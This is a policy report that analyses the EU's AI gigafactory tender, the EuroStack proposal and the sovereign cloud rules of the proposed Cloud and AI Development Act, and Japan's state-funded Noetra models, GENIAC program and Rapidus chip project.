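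The numbers follow from the size rule in Regulation 2026/150. EuroHPC JU treats JUPITER, a German supercomputer with the power of about 24,000 H100 chips, as the most powerful AI factory. Three to four times that power is 72,000 to 96,000 H100s, which EuroHPC JU evidently rounded up to 75,000 and 100,000. A medium site in phase 1 would therefore be about as powerful as JUPITER, which Europe already has.

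These figures are in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. The H100 dates from 2022, and EuroHPC JU expects bidders to install the newest processors available, each of which counts as several H100s. A site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s may contain far fewer than 100,000 chips.

A consortium can also spread its chips across several sites, possibly in different countries. It qualifies as large if one site has at least 75,000 chips and the total reaches 100,000. EuroHPC JU gives the example of a site with 75,000 chips in one country and a site with 50,000 in another. Spreading out the chips matters little for inference but makes it harder to use all of them for a single training run.

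At minimum size, the seven sites together would have 220,000 H100-equivalents in phase 1 and 600,000 in phase 2. The phase 2 total is about 3.5% of Stanford HAI's worldwide figure of 17.1 million, and slightly below Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That share would be lower by the time the sites opened, because sales of AI computing power are growing quickly. Consortia may build more than the minimum, and the three million GPUs that companies mentioned in 2025 suggest that some once wanted to.

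### The deadline moves three times

Companies originally had until 12 November 2026 to submit bids. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the deadline had moved to 3 December because no bids had arrived. The lack of bids is weak evidence of failure, because companies rarely submit bids this large three weeks early.

On 5 November EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for the medium sites only, to 4 February 2027, so that all member states could complete their national budget procedures and submit their financial commitments, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon a few days later that the delay was very regrettable and that member states had asked for it to organize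 the financing and contracts, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA*.

At the end of November, EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for the large sites again, to 30 December. El Derecho reports that this extension was meant to give bidders more time to prepare. Spain is bidding for a large site through a consortium of the national and Catalan governments, the bank Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing.

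In early December the deadlines were still 30 December for large sites and 4 February for medium ones, but at least one bid was in trouble. The German newspaper Handelsblatt, citing three insiders, reported that the telecoms company Vodafone and the cloud provider Ionos had left a consortium planned by the construction company Hochtief. Presse Augsburg reported that all three companies declined to comment. It is unclear whether Hochtief will find other partners. The German government wants at least one of the seven sites.

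The Commission had hoped the first sites would be running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). In Lisbon, Virkkunen hoped only that the projects could begin within a year. A consortium that signed its contract in November 2027 would have until May 2029 to open. The schedule leaves little room for further delay because the firm €1 billion comes from a budget that ends in December 2027.

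### Who will use the computing

The gigafactories may struggle to find customers. Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, relays a report in which three participants in the competition describe growing skepticism about the business model. Industry experts in the same report say the main concern is demand, because very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own AI models. Fakti names none of these people, and the participants may be hoping for better terms. But the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation with less to gain, had raised the same doubt earlier, arguing in *Built For Purpose?* that the program should give more weight to demand.

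Some of the companies that could use or run a gigafactory are already building data centers outside the EU program. Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, announced a $1.2 billion data center investment in Sweden and has raised hundreds of millions of euros for a site near Paris, according to Techzine's *EU's €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*. A Czech company, České Radiokomunikace, wants a gigafactory near Prague, but e15 reports that it has already started on the data center and will run it even if its bid fails. European AI data centers can therefore attract money without EU help. That is good for European computing, but it makes it less clear what the gigafactories would add, and Mistral may need less of their capacity.

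The experts Fakti cites also complain that a gigafactory must split its computing equally between training and inference, when demand is closer to 30% training and 70% inference. The tender's 50/50 rule is a different split, and it covers only the computing time that public bodies buy at medium sites. Half of that time is for a managed platform on which developers build, train and run their own models, and half is for ready-made services, such as translation or document analysis, that use models already installed at the site. At large sites the split is 60/40. The public buyers can shift the shares by up to 10% in the first contract and change them freely in later ones.

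Most training would happen on the developer platform, while the ready-made services are mainly for inference, which may be how the complaint arose. But developers can also run finished models on the platform, so the rule does not determine how much of the public share goes to training, and it does not apply to the computing time that the consortium sells to everyone else.

Public money appears to cover more than the chips, contrary to Fakti's report, because the earlier guidance counted networking and software as equipment. It does not cover buildings, staff or electricity. Electricity matters a lot because it can cost two or three times as much in the EU as in the United States or China, according to the Commission's June report.

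CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, recommended putting the gigafactories in the countries with the cheapest clean power. That would work for training, which can happen far from users, but inference needs to be close to them to respond quickly. If the experts are right that most demand is for inference, a remote site with cheap electricity would serve customers poorly. The choice of country also depends first on which governments have pledged money, whatever their electricity costs.

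The Commission has responded to doubts about demand by saying that European customers want something ordinary cloud companies cannot provide. "This is not just about raw compute power, it's about sovereign compute," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said, according to Techzine. He said European industry wants its data under European law, without interference from other countries. Hospitals, ministries and banks may well want that. France has promised to buy €100 million of computing from a gigafactory on its soil for its public administrations, including research and hospitals.

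This is better evidence of who might want a gigafactory than of how much they would pay. The French order is public money that already counts toward the matching share, and a consortium also needs private customers. Bidders must show letters of intent or advance contracts from such customers, not all of whom have to be European.

### American chips

When the Commission opened the call, it also announced letters of intent with three American chip designers, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. According to Eunews (2026), the companies intend to supply chips to the winning consortia, and the Commission wanted to give the consortia easy access to hardware. El Derecho reports that Brussels links the letters to its recent trade deal with the United States. The program is meant to reduce dependence on American technology, but it began with plans for American companies to supply it with chips.

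No consortium has to buy American, since it may choose suppliers from Europe or "like-minded" countries. In practice it has little choice, because European companies do not make comparable chips in quantity. The letters could help a new European consortium with no track record, which might otherwise wait a long time for its order because every large AI company in the world wants the same chips.

The gigafactories would not help much if the United States restricted chip exports. Even if Nvidia promised to supply them, the Commerce Department could block the sales. Chips already in Europe would keep working after an embargo, but the sites would need repairs, software updates and, within a few years, new chips. An embargo in 2028 would come when most of the sites were between phase 1 and phase 2 and still had to buy more than half of their chips.

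EuroHPC JU asks for more independence in software than in hardware. Bidders must plan for cloud and AI software under European control, running within four years of the site opening and open-source where possible. It only encourages them to add European-designed chips by phase 2, if they judge these mature and competitive enough. The Commission hopes that steady orders from the gigafactories will help European chip designers, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*.

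### American customers

The rules on who runs a gigafactory are stricter. Every consortium needs a coordinator that EU entities or citizens control, and the coordinator must actually lead the project. The company that hosts the site must be established in a member state. Staff of the host company or the coordinator must run the critical systems from inside the EU, and the site's operational data must stay in the EU under a member state's law. A public governance body must approve major changes of ownership.

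The consortium's other members can be companies from any OECD country, including the United States, or from countries that have signed certain cooperation agreements. EuroHPC JU counts Pax Silica as one of these agreements.

Open Future argues that the companies with enough demand to fill a gigafactory will probably include the same technology giants whose dominance the program is supposed to reduce. Consortia may sign up "anchor customers", large buyers whose long contracts make a site profitable, and the tender lists hyperscalers as an example. These customers can keep control of the computing capacity they rent and the services they sell from it, and those services may fall outside the site's sovereignty conditions. Open Future cites the Commission's study for a proposed EU cloud law, which found that new data center space in Europe often goes to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because their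 contracts pay back the investment faster.

Open Future is probably right about the business incentives. A bidder with few European customers and only €40 to 80 million a year in firm public money would be foolish to turn away a hyperscaler. Washington could make the same legal demands of an American cloud service in a gigafactory as of one in any other European data center.

The tender does set some limits. The consortium must screen all users, including those of the hyperscalers, and the public governance body must approve access agreements with foreign entities that might raise concerns about the EU's security or autonomy. Bidders also need a schedule for bringing in more European customers over time. The building, power supply and management would remain under European control, so the EU would have more influence over the site than it has over a data center that Microsoft owns. How much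 that influence matters depends on whether the governance body would ever refuse a customer that the site relies on for revenue.

In March 2026, before the call, the German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) and a partner organization asked EuroHPC JU for a stricter rule that would exclude any consortium in which a non-European hyperscaler has a dominant or controlling position. The requirement for a European coordinator meets part of that request. But a hyperscaler can also gain influence by renting most of a site's capacity, without owning any of it. The tender's definition of control includes "commercial links conferring control", so the EU could object in an extreme case.

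Open Future also questions the scale of the sites. It argues that building very large data centers before the demand exists assumes European companies and researchers will need this kind of computing, and steers them toward it. The same could be said of almost any infrastructure, and Europe would find it hard to train large models without some very large sites. But the objection is fair if few companies want to train models, as the experts in Fakti's account say.

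Public bodies would have only a limited claim on the machines. They would own a guaranteed share of computing time for five years, spread among commercial customers' jobs. If a government needed most of a site at once, for example to train a large model after losing access to American ones, the consortium would have to make room only on a "best-efforts basis" and by mutual agreement.

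## EuroStack and the dispute over what counts as sovereign

A gigafactory would put a large data center under European management, but its chips would be American, and many of its customers might be too. In February 2025, the same week that von der Leyen announced the gigafactories, *EuroStack* (Bria, Timmers and Gernone, 2025) called for a much bigger effort, in which Europe would build its own alternatives at every layer of digital technology, from chips and cloud computing to AI models.

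American companies sell "sovereign clouds" to European governments, critics call many of these products "sovereignty washing", and the European Commission wants to write a definition of sovereignty into law. They disagree mainly about whether a service owned by an American company can be sovereign.

### What EuroStack proposes

Francesca Bria, an innovation economist, led the EuroStack report for the Bertelsmann Stiftung. Open Future's *EuroStack* (2025) traces the report to a cross-party initiative in the European Parliament. The economist Cristina Caffarra had already published a pitch for the idea, and Stéfane Fermigier had compiled a list of European open-source software that could fill parts of the stack.

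A stack is a set of technologies in which each layer runs on the one below it. EuroStack has seven layers: raw materials and energy, chips, networks, connected devices, cloud infrastructure, software platforms, and data and AI. Control of one layer is worth less if a foreign supplier can withdraw the layer beneath it. For example, a French AI model on a French cloud still depends on whoever supplies and repairs the chips.

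Bria and her co-authors want €300 billion of investment, according to IO+'s *Europe must build its own digital future, EuroStack report urges* (2025). That is thirty times the maximum public bodies might spend on the gigafactories. The plan includes a European Sovereign Tech Fund, which Bertelsmann Stiftung's *EuroStack* describes as a way to attract talent and expand European chipmaking, AI clouds and open-source products.

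EuroStack also calls for a "Buy European" rule, under which public bodies would favor European suppliers. A cloud company has to pay for data centers and software long before it has enough customers to cover the cost, so a small European company struggles to match Amazon's prices or range of services. Public bodies could be the customers it needs to grow.

Bria and colleagues argue for EuroStack by pointing out that Europe imports more than 80% of its digital technology and that 70% of the world's foundational AI models come from the United States. The import figure overstates how easily another country could cut Europe off, because it counts products like laptops, which keep working after a trade dispute, along with cloud services, which a provider can stop the same day.

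The European Commission reports in the memorandum to its proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) that European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Three foreign hyperscalers hold over 70%.

Nearly two years after the report, EuroStack is still a proposal without a budget. Its ideas on cloud services and public purchasing have had the most influence on EU policy, which has adopted them in a much weaker form.

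### Demands for data and orders to stop service

The United States could demand a European customer's data from an American cloud company, or it could order the company to stop serving that customer. These are separate legal powers, and a safeguard against one may not protect against the other.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its possession or control when American authorities make a valid legal demand, wherever the data is stored. Investigators normally need a judge's warrant to read the content of emails or files, but European governments have no role in approving it. Lawyers at the University of Cologne, in an opinion for the German interior ministry, concluded that the duty extends to data in EU data centers, according to Digital Magazin's *Cloud* (2026).

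In June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's director of public and legal affairs in France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, but added that this had never happened.

Carniaux's answer confirmed what the law allows but is not evidence that American authorities have misused the power. Governments that hold tax or health records still have reason to care, because they must plan for the next ten or twenty years.

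Microsoft lets some customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, so it cannot read their stored data or hand over anything useful. This works well for archives but less well for AI, because a computer usually has to decrypt data before a model can process it. Some newer chips narrow this gap by shielding data from the cloud operator during processing, but encryption cannot keep a service running after the provider switches it off.

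The best-known dispute over a cutoff concerns the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In February 2025 the Trump administration sanctioned Karim Khan, the court's chief prosecutor, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. American companies risk penalties for providing services to a sanctioned person. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

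Microsoft denied ever stopping or suspending its services to the court. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's "disconnection." In both versions, Khan lost his account and the court as a whole kept its service. Neither version makes clear whether Microsoft or the court disconnected him, or how much choice the court had.

The distinction matters more for Microsoft's reputation than for a government deciding where to keep its email, because in either case an American sanctions decision ended a European-based official's use of an American service. But the sanctions named one person, so the episode does not show that Washington would cut off a whole ministry. The Anthropic order a year later is stronger evidence of that risk.

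### Three tests, applied to Amazon's European cloud

People who argue about sovereign clouds are often applying different tests:

1. Location: does the data center stand in Europe?
2. Control: who owns the provider, and who runs it day to day?
3. Continuity: would the service keep working if Washington objected?

A service that passes the location test may fail the other two. Hosting in Europe can help with European privacy rules and connection speed, but the CLOUD Act's reach depends on who controls the data, so location alone does not remove US legal authority over it.

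*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, July 2026) surveys what companies sell as AI sovereignty, including the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which Amazon's cloud division recently launched. The authors disclose that their institute, Stanford HAI, has received money from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and that one of the four is a consultant to Google. Their conclusions are not favorable to the companies.

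Amazon's cloud passes the location test. It is in the EU and is physically and logically separate from the rest of Amazon's infrastructure, so a failure in an American data center should not bring it down.

Only EU residents operate the service, and Amazon plans to require EU citizenship. But Amazon owns the whole business through German subsidiaries, and a US court could order the parent company to produce data held by a subsidiary if the court finds that the parent controls the data. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that Amazon's arrangement gives customers narrower legal protection than the services that Google and Microsoft offer through European-owned partners.

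Continuity is the hardest test to judge because nobody has tried it, and Amazon's cloud cannot be said to pass. The separate infrastructure and local staff might keep the service running for a while without help from Amazon's headquarters in Seattle. Amazon and Microsoft have also promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services, but they could lose, or have to obey while the case is pending. Anthropic objected to the June order but still switched off its models the day it arrived. If the US government ordered Amazon to stop the service, the German managers would have to choose between their owner's instructions and their European customers' contracts.

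Other American offers do better on some tests of sovereignty. In France, the defense company Thales owns most of S3NS, which runs a cloud on Google's technology, and Bleu, a joint venture of French companies, does the same with Microsoft's. French ownership makes it much harder for an American court to demand data. But S3NS depends on Google for software updates, and Bleu depends on Microsoft, and Washington could restrict those updates as exports. If it did, the existing software would probably keep working at first, then become less secure as newly found flaws went unrepaired.

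The hyperscalers also sell clouds, mostly to defense and intelligence agencies, that run inside the customer's own secure site with no connection to the provider's global network. These should keep working longest after a cutoff, but the Stanford survey notes doubts about how isolated some of them are and cites a think tank's warning that many European defense agencies could still be exposed to a "kill switch".

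European companies such as OVHcloud in France and STACKIT in Germany can fully pass the location and control tests, but every company in the survey still depends on something important from abroad, such as Nvidia's chips. European servers would not have kept Fable 5 available to their users. Open-weight models avoid that problem because a user who has downloaded one can keep running it on any suitable computer.

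Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these products more often change the form of dependence than remove it. That change can still be valuable. A French hospital that moved from Microsoft to Bleu would still rely on Microsoft's engineers, but it would greatly reduce the risk of an American demand for its patients' records.

### The Commission's four levels

The Commission first had to define a sovereign cloud when it set out to buy one for its own offices. For the 2025 tender, it drew up eight criteria, including legal jurisdiction, supply chain and security. In April 2026 it gave the work to four consortia of mainly European providers, Digital Magazin reports. The Commission hopes other public bodies will follow its example, but they don't have to.

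The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would make some of this compulsory. The Commission published it on 3 June 2026, nine days before the Anthropic order, in a package with a new chips law. The draft cites the risk that "unilateral decisions by third-country actors" could interrupt services, and it sorts cloud services for public bodies into four levels. The shares in the last column are the Commission's expectations as reported by Digital Magazin, except for level 4, which is the remainder.

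| Level | Who may control the provider | Other main requirements | Expected share of government data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | Provider, infrastructure and data in the EU; provider assesses itself | 70% |
| 2 | Anyone, if the provider proves that a foreign owner or state cannot reach the data or disrupt the service | Staff in the EU; independent audit | 20% |
| 3 | Europeans, or owners from countries the Commission has approved | Staff are EU citizens | 9% |
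| 4 | Europeans only | No foreign control over the software | 1% |

Each EU government would assess which of its activities help preserve public order, for example in defense, policing, energy or health, and assign them level 2, 3 or 4. Every other public body would need only level 1. Buyers could ignore the levels in exceptional cases, such as when no suitable service exists or compliance would be disproportionately expensive.

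Level 1 is essentially the location test, which American hyperscalers can already pass with their European data centers. Level 2 contains a continuity test. Under the European Commission's criteria, an American-owned provider must show that its owner cannot make it comply with foreign sanctions or embargoes that EU or national law does not recognize, and it is unclear how it could do so. Levels 3 and 4 add the control test.

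Read literally, the level 2 requirement would exclude Amazon's European cloud, since no technical safeguard cancels a parent company's duty to obey American law. If auditors instead accept separate infrastructure and a promise to fight in court, level 2 would offer little more protection than level 1. The authority in the country where the provider has its main European base would decide first. Authorities in other countries could object, and the Commission would settle disputes.

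The law also leaves room for American companies at level 3, because the Commission could approve a foreign country, whose providers may then apply. To qualify, the country must have no measures that compel a provider to disrupt its service or that impede the supply of "state-of-the-art technologies and services". It must also open its own market and public contracts to European cloud companies. The June order against Anthropic restricted such technology, so the United States should fail on the plain wording. But the news site netzpolitik.org thinks the law could still let American companies in, and the Commission, which would decide, also has a trade relationship with Washington to protect.

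The sovereignty levels do not cover hardware. A level 4 cloud, the highest grade, could run entirely on Nvidia chips, so it would not protect a customer from an American chip embargo. Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026) reports that the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips. The proposed chips law is supposed to help, but new factories take years to build.

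The draft keeps "Buy European" only as a tiebreaker. Public bodies that buy innovative cloud services or AI systems would have to give credit to bidders who help build a European industry, for example by using European hardware. But the credit must be "ancillary and not decisive", so a European company with a much worse or more expensive offer would still lose to Microsoft.

The Commission also wants to triple the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years by speeding up permits. The draft does not limit who may build the data centers, and the European Pirate Party warns that this could strengthen the large American companies. More American data centers in Europe would do little to change who controls the computing.

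Europe's ambitions for frontier AI have also shrunk. The June proposal lists frontier AI among its "grand challenges" for research. In September, von der Leyen said that Europe does not have to develop frontier technology itself to gain the most value from it, and that its advantage lies in industrial data. This approach may be a sensible use of limited money, but it leaves the most capable models under American control.

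### Too weak or too expensive

In Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), the digital sovereignty advocates Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion argue that the proposal is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help a European open-source industry grow. They object that the Commission treats dependence on a few foreign companies as an information security problem. A security audit checks whether a particular service is safe enough for a particular task, not whether one company has too much of the market. The Commission itself expects 70% of government data to need only level 1, which supports their argument.

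American technology companies object to the cost. The think tank ECIPE estimates that the law could cost €115 billion over ten years, while the Commission's upper estimate is €18 billion, according to ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*. CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, paid for the research. ECIPE argues that the Commission ignored the work of redesigning software. Companies build their programs around one provider's databases, security tools and AI services, and must rewrite much of the code to switch providers.

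The point about software is a good one, since servers are the easy part of moving a large organization between systems. The total is much less convincing. As much as €80 billion of it comes from costs to private companies, and the Commission's draft lets them decide whether to assess their own cloud services. The Commission could later impose requirements on critical sectors such as banking and energy, but the estimate assumes that it would use that power widely. ECIPE puts direct costs to public budgets at €33.3 billion, still nearly twice the Commission's upper estimate.

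Another, more general argument against separate clouds is that a global provider can build a service once, sell it everywhere, and shift spare capacity to whichever customers are busy. An isolated European copy needs its own data centers, staff and reserve capacity, and may get new AI services later. Meinhardt and colleagues agree that sovereign versions cost more and are harder to run. Idle machines are already a problem, and the Commission's draft aims to raise average server use in EU data centers toward 50%. Splitting customers among more clouds would probably make that harder, and the waste would be greatest for AI chips, which are expensive and lose value quickly.

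Fragmentation within the EU could be worse than a split from the United States. France already has its own strict cloud security standard, SecNumCloud, and a provider that had to satisfy 27 different national standards would struggle to grow as large as its American rivals. A single EU framework could reduce this fragmentation if governments applied it consistently.

CCIA Europe wants the EU to limit the rules to sensitive data with a proven risk, replace ownership and nationality requirements with technical safeguards, and exempt trusted partner countries. Technical safeguards such as customer-held keys may often be enough against demands for data under the CLOUD Act, but they would do little if the US cut off service.

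Some customers are paying for more independence without waiting for a law. ITPro reports that, according to the consultancy Gartner, a fifth of European computing workloads are shifting to local clouds and regional spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure will triple between 2025 and 2027. Some of that money will go to the American companies' own sovereign products.

### Where the law stands

On 11 November 2026 the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act presented a draft report, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). Diego Solier is a Spanish conservative and Reinier van Lanschot a Dutch Green, so concern about dependence extends across the political spectrum. They warn of "label shopping", where a provider seeks recognition in the country that applies the rules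 most loosely, and want common standards and accredited auditors. Van Lanschot complained that Europe's critical systems depend on foreign technology and that "someone else can switch it off".

techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* describes two larger changes. A fixed list would replace each government's freedom to decide which sectors need which level. Private companies in critical sectors would also have to assess whether their most important activities need level 2, 3 or 4, though their ordinary office systems could stay where they are. The second change would make ECIPE's estimate of private costs more relevant. techUK represents British technology companies, which the EU would treat as foreign under the same rules as American ones.

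The draft report is not Parliament's final position, and the national governments, which must also agree, have only begun to examine the text. Ireland, which chairs their meetings until the end of December, aims to produce a progress report by then, according to IAPP's *The EU's proposed CADA*. The law would apply one year after it entered into force, and public bodies that had to change providers would then have up to 12 months to move. If the EU adopted it in 2027, a ministry that uses an American cloud today might not have to leave until 2029.

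## Japan's state-backed computing and models

Japan is paying one company, Noetra, to develop AI models that a state agency will own. The models are mainly for robots, factories and self-driving vehicles. Noetra plans to use a cluster of about 27,500 Rubin chips, Nvidia's newest, from 2028.

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) sets the policy, and NEDO, a public agency that funds industrial research, awards the contracts. METI also subsidizes smaller AI developers through a program called GENIAC, supports Japanese cloud companies, and funds Rapidus, which wants to manufacture advanced chips in Japan.

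### How Noetra works

SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda lead Noetra, which has 44 investors. The investor list Noetra published in July includes the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, Nippon Steel, Japan's three largest banks, and two AI developers, Preferred Networks and Sakana AI. Many of Noetra's engineers are on loan from these companies and from AIST, a national research institute.

Noetra is working toward "physical AI", which controls machines and needs a multimodal model that handles images, sound and sensor readings as well as text. The web has plenty of text but little data on how a machine tool heats up and wears out. Japanese factories have that data, and METI wants a domestic model that the factories can safely train on it.

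METI will judge the project using its *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026), which sets Noetra the modest first aim of matching the open-weight models that Japanese companies already use. The work on robots and factories builds on that.

NEDO invited bids on 24 March 2026 and gave companies about a month. Every bid had to cover the whole project, including the models and the supporting research, which left little room for smaller rivals. On 30 June the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, announced that Noetra and AIST had won, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026). Noetra will build the models, and AIST will do research with institutes in the United States, Canada, France and Britain.

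METI budgeted ¥387.3 billion for the fiscal year that began in April 2026, although another page of the same plan gives ¥378.3 billion. News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others* puts the expected total at about ¥1 trillion over five years. At SiliconANGLE's (2026) exchange rate, that is $6.28 billion, and the first year alone is about $2.4 billion, roughly what the EU and its member states have firmly committed to all seven gigafactories.

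The later money is less certain. In its rules for bidders, NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026), the agency treats the amounts after the first year as provisional and reserves the right to cut or cancel the project. Outside experts will review it at least once a year. The main dates are:

- March 2027: end of the fiscal year in which Noetra plans its first model, for reasoning and language
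- April 2027: construction of the cluster starts
- March 2028: NEDO's first contract with Noetra ends
- June 2028: the cluster starts operating
- March 2029: Noetra should have a model that handles text, images, video and audio
- March 2031: the project ends, with a model that also understands space and physical properties

The cluster will therefore not have run yet when NEDO has to decide whether to extend the contract. NEDO will have one or two early models to judge by, which Noetra will have trained on computers rented from Japanese providers.

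The cluster will have 140 megawatts of data center capacity (Nvidia, 2026), roughly as much as one of the EU's seven gigafactories at full size. The Taiwanese news report *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (蕃新聞, 2026) places it in Sakai, near Osaka.

The EU will buy computing time from private owners, whereas Japan's NEDO commissions the development of models, because it doubts that any private Japanese company could afford the chips alone. In return, NEDO keeps the intellectual property in the models, so that many companies can use them as shared infrastructure and no single company has exclusive rights.

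It is unclear who outside Japan will get the models. NEDO promises to release the trained parameters within Japan during the project. Noetra says only that it will make models "available externally" in stages, and Nvidia calls them open. When a reporter asked Akazawa about exporting the technology, he said that developers in Japan would get it and that some might use it in business overseas. An ally therefore could not count on being able to run a Noetra model itself, which also matters for proposals to pool Japanese, Korean and European capacity.

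Noetra has a stronger case that demand will exist than most gigafactory bidders do, because its investors include companies that would use its models, though investing does not commit them to do so. METI's main test is whether, by fiscal 2030, 80% of the state-supported companies putting physical AI to use are building on Noetra's models. The ministry could influence those companies' choices through the conditions it attaches to the support.

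### GENIAC and the other Japanese models

GENIAC began in February 2024 and pays part of companies' computing costs for developing models. It has completed three rounds, and METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026) announced a fourth in June 2026. This year GENIAC added support for robot models and for turning factory records into AI training data. METI sees the programs as two layers, with GENIAC companies building specialized models on top of the general model that Noetra provides.

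Until Noetra has a model, state-backed Japanese developers build on foreign ones. NEDO's *独自映像データを活用した防犯ドメイン特化VLM基盤モデルの研究開発* describes a model for interpreting security camera footage that is based on Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba could not withdraw the downloaded copy, but could stop publishing new versions.

Several Japanese companies have trained models from scratch. Preferred Networks began selling PLaMo 3.0 Prime in June 2026, which it developed using results from joint research with NICT, a state research institute. In October SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company, opened a free trial of six models for tasks such as writing, search and translation, according to Mynavi News' *SB Intuitions、「Sarashinaサービス」無償ベータ版を公開* (2026).

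On 4 December Fujitsu announced a model that it says beat Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B on 21 of 26 benchmarks, with an average score of 56.5% against 37.6%. It did not publish the individual scores, according to HeadTopics' *富士通、国産LLM「Kozuchi PHOTON 35B A3B」を開発し性能向上を公表*. Even if the figures are accurate, the comparison is with a small open-weight model that is far from the frontier.

Sakana AI used to adapt foreign open-weight models for Japanese users. In October it said it would train its own, starting with a small one in December, and that it hoped to publish that model's parameters in spring 2027 (HeadTopics, *Sakana AIが独自大規模言語モデル開発へ「Sawara」事前学習開始*). Sakana, Fujitsu, SoftBank and Preferred Networks are all developing their own models and investing in Noetra. Their models would give Japan alternatives if Noetra failed, but the companies are dividing a limited supply of engineers between Noetra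 and their own models.

### Domestic clouds and Rapidus

METI has subsidized AI chips for Japanese cloud companies since 2023. One of them, Sakura Internet, has offered PLaMo 3.0 Prime since August 2026 on a service that keeps computing, network traffic and stored data inside Japan, according to Mynavi News' *さくらインターネット、PFN、NICTが生成AIの「能動的評価基盤」社会実装へ、変化するリスクを継続評価* (2026). A Japanese company can already use a Japanese model on a Japanese cloud. This arrangement passes the tests of location and control used in the European debate, although American companies designed the chips.

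Rapidus is the slowest part of the policy. Eight large Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded it in 2022 with government backing. Rapidus plans to mass-produce 2-nanometer chips, the newest generation, on the northern island of Hokkaido from 2027. By July 2025 it had made working test transistors, but that is still a long way from selling chips in volume at a competitive price.

Japan's development money has come through a METI program that began as support for telecoms technology. The program receives ¥673.8 billion for fiscal 2026, according to METI's budget sheet, *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業*, and that sum has to cover chip manufacturing as well as AI models.

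Rapidus would mainly reduce Japan's dependence on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, where the main danger is a Chinese blockade or attack. It would do much less to reduce dependence on the United States, because its manufacturing process is based on technology from the American company IBM and its factory would need chip designs from elsewhere. Unless Nvidia had its chips made there, or a Japanese company designed a good substitute, Noetra would still need to buy Nvidia chips made by Nvidia's usual manufacturers.

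### Japan's stated motives

Official documents focus mostly on industry. METI wants Japanese companies to win more than 30% of the world market for AI robots by 2040, worth about ¥20 trillion. Japan is strong in factory equipment but behind the United States and China in chatbots, so robots are a sensible place to compete.

The second reason is Japan's aging population. Akazawa's robot strategy calls for about 10 million robots by 2040 in 18 areas of work, including health care and food service. He named disaster response and care for older people as fields where Japan has useful data. Given the industrial motive and the labor shortage, Japan would probably want these models even if it were certain of American supply.

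Language and culture play a smaller part. Noetra's first model should have advanced Japanese, and NICT is developing automatic tests of how well AI models fit Japanese law and culture. NICT, Sakura Internet and Preferred Networks worry that foreign models are spreading before anyone has checked them properly for use in Japan. In October they also listed the sudden change or suspension of a model as a supply risk. Two of the three sell domestic alternatives and benefit from that worry, but the Anthropic order four months earlier had shown that the risk was realistic.

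NEDO was concerned about foreign supply before the order. In March 2026 its *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画* warned that foreign developers' business strategies, and their countries' energy situations, could determine how much electricity Japanese AI uses. This is serious because Japan imports most of its energy. The warning may also reflect the funding rules, since bidders had to show that the project would help cut Japan's carbon emissions.

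The same plan comes closest to an official statement of hedging. NEDO writes that whether a market exists for general-purpose models may depend heavily on foreign governments applying their trade controls beyond their borders. The reasoning seems to be that few Japanese companies will pay for a domestic model while good foreign ones are available. If a foreign government restricted those, many companies would need a domestic model at once, but building one would take years. No private company can base a business plan on such an event, so the state pays. NEDO's short project summary, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, also lists continuity of supply as a concern, alongside Japan's growing payments abroad for digital services.

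NEDO does not name a country. The United States fits best because American companies supply most of the chips and the leading models, and American export rules apply to products made elsewhere. China is also possible because some Japanese developers build on Chinese models.

Japanese officials are more direct about China. The day before Akazawa announced Noetra's selection, China had added 20 Japanese companies and organizations to a list that bars them from receiving goods with military uses, including rare earths. Akazawa called this "entirely unacceptable" and said that earlier Chinese controls had already delayed permits and customs checks for Japanese companies. Noetra can't solve this supply problem, and many of the motors that robots need use magnets made from rare earths, so Japan's plan for robots depends on Chinese minerals as well as American chips.

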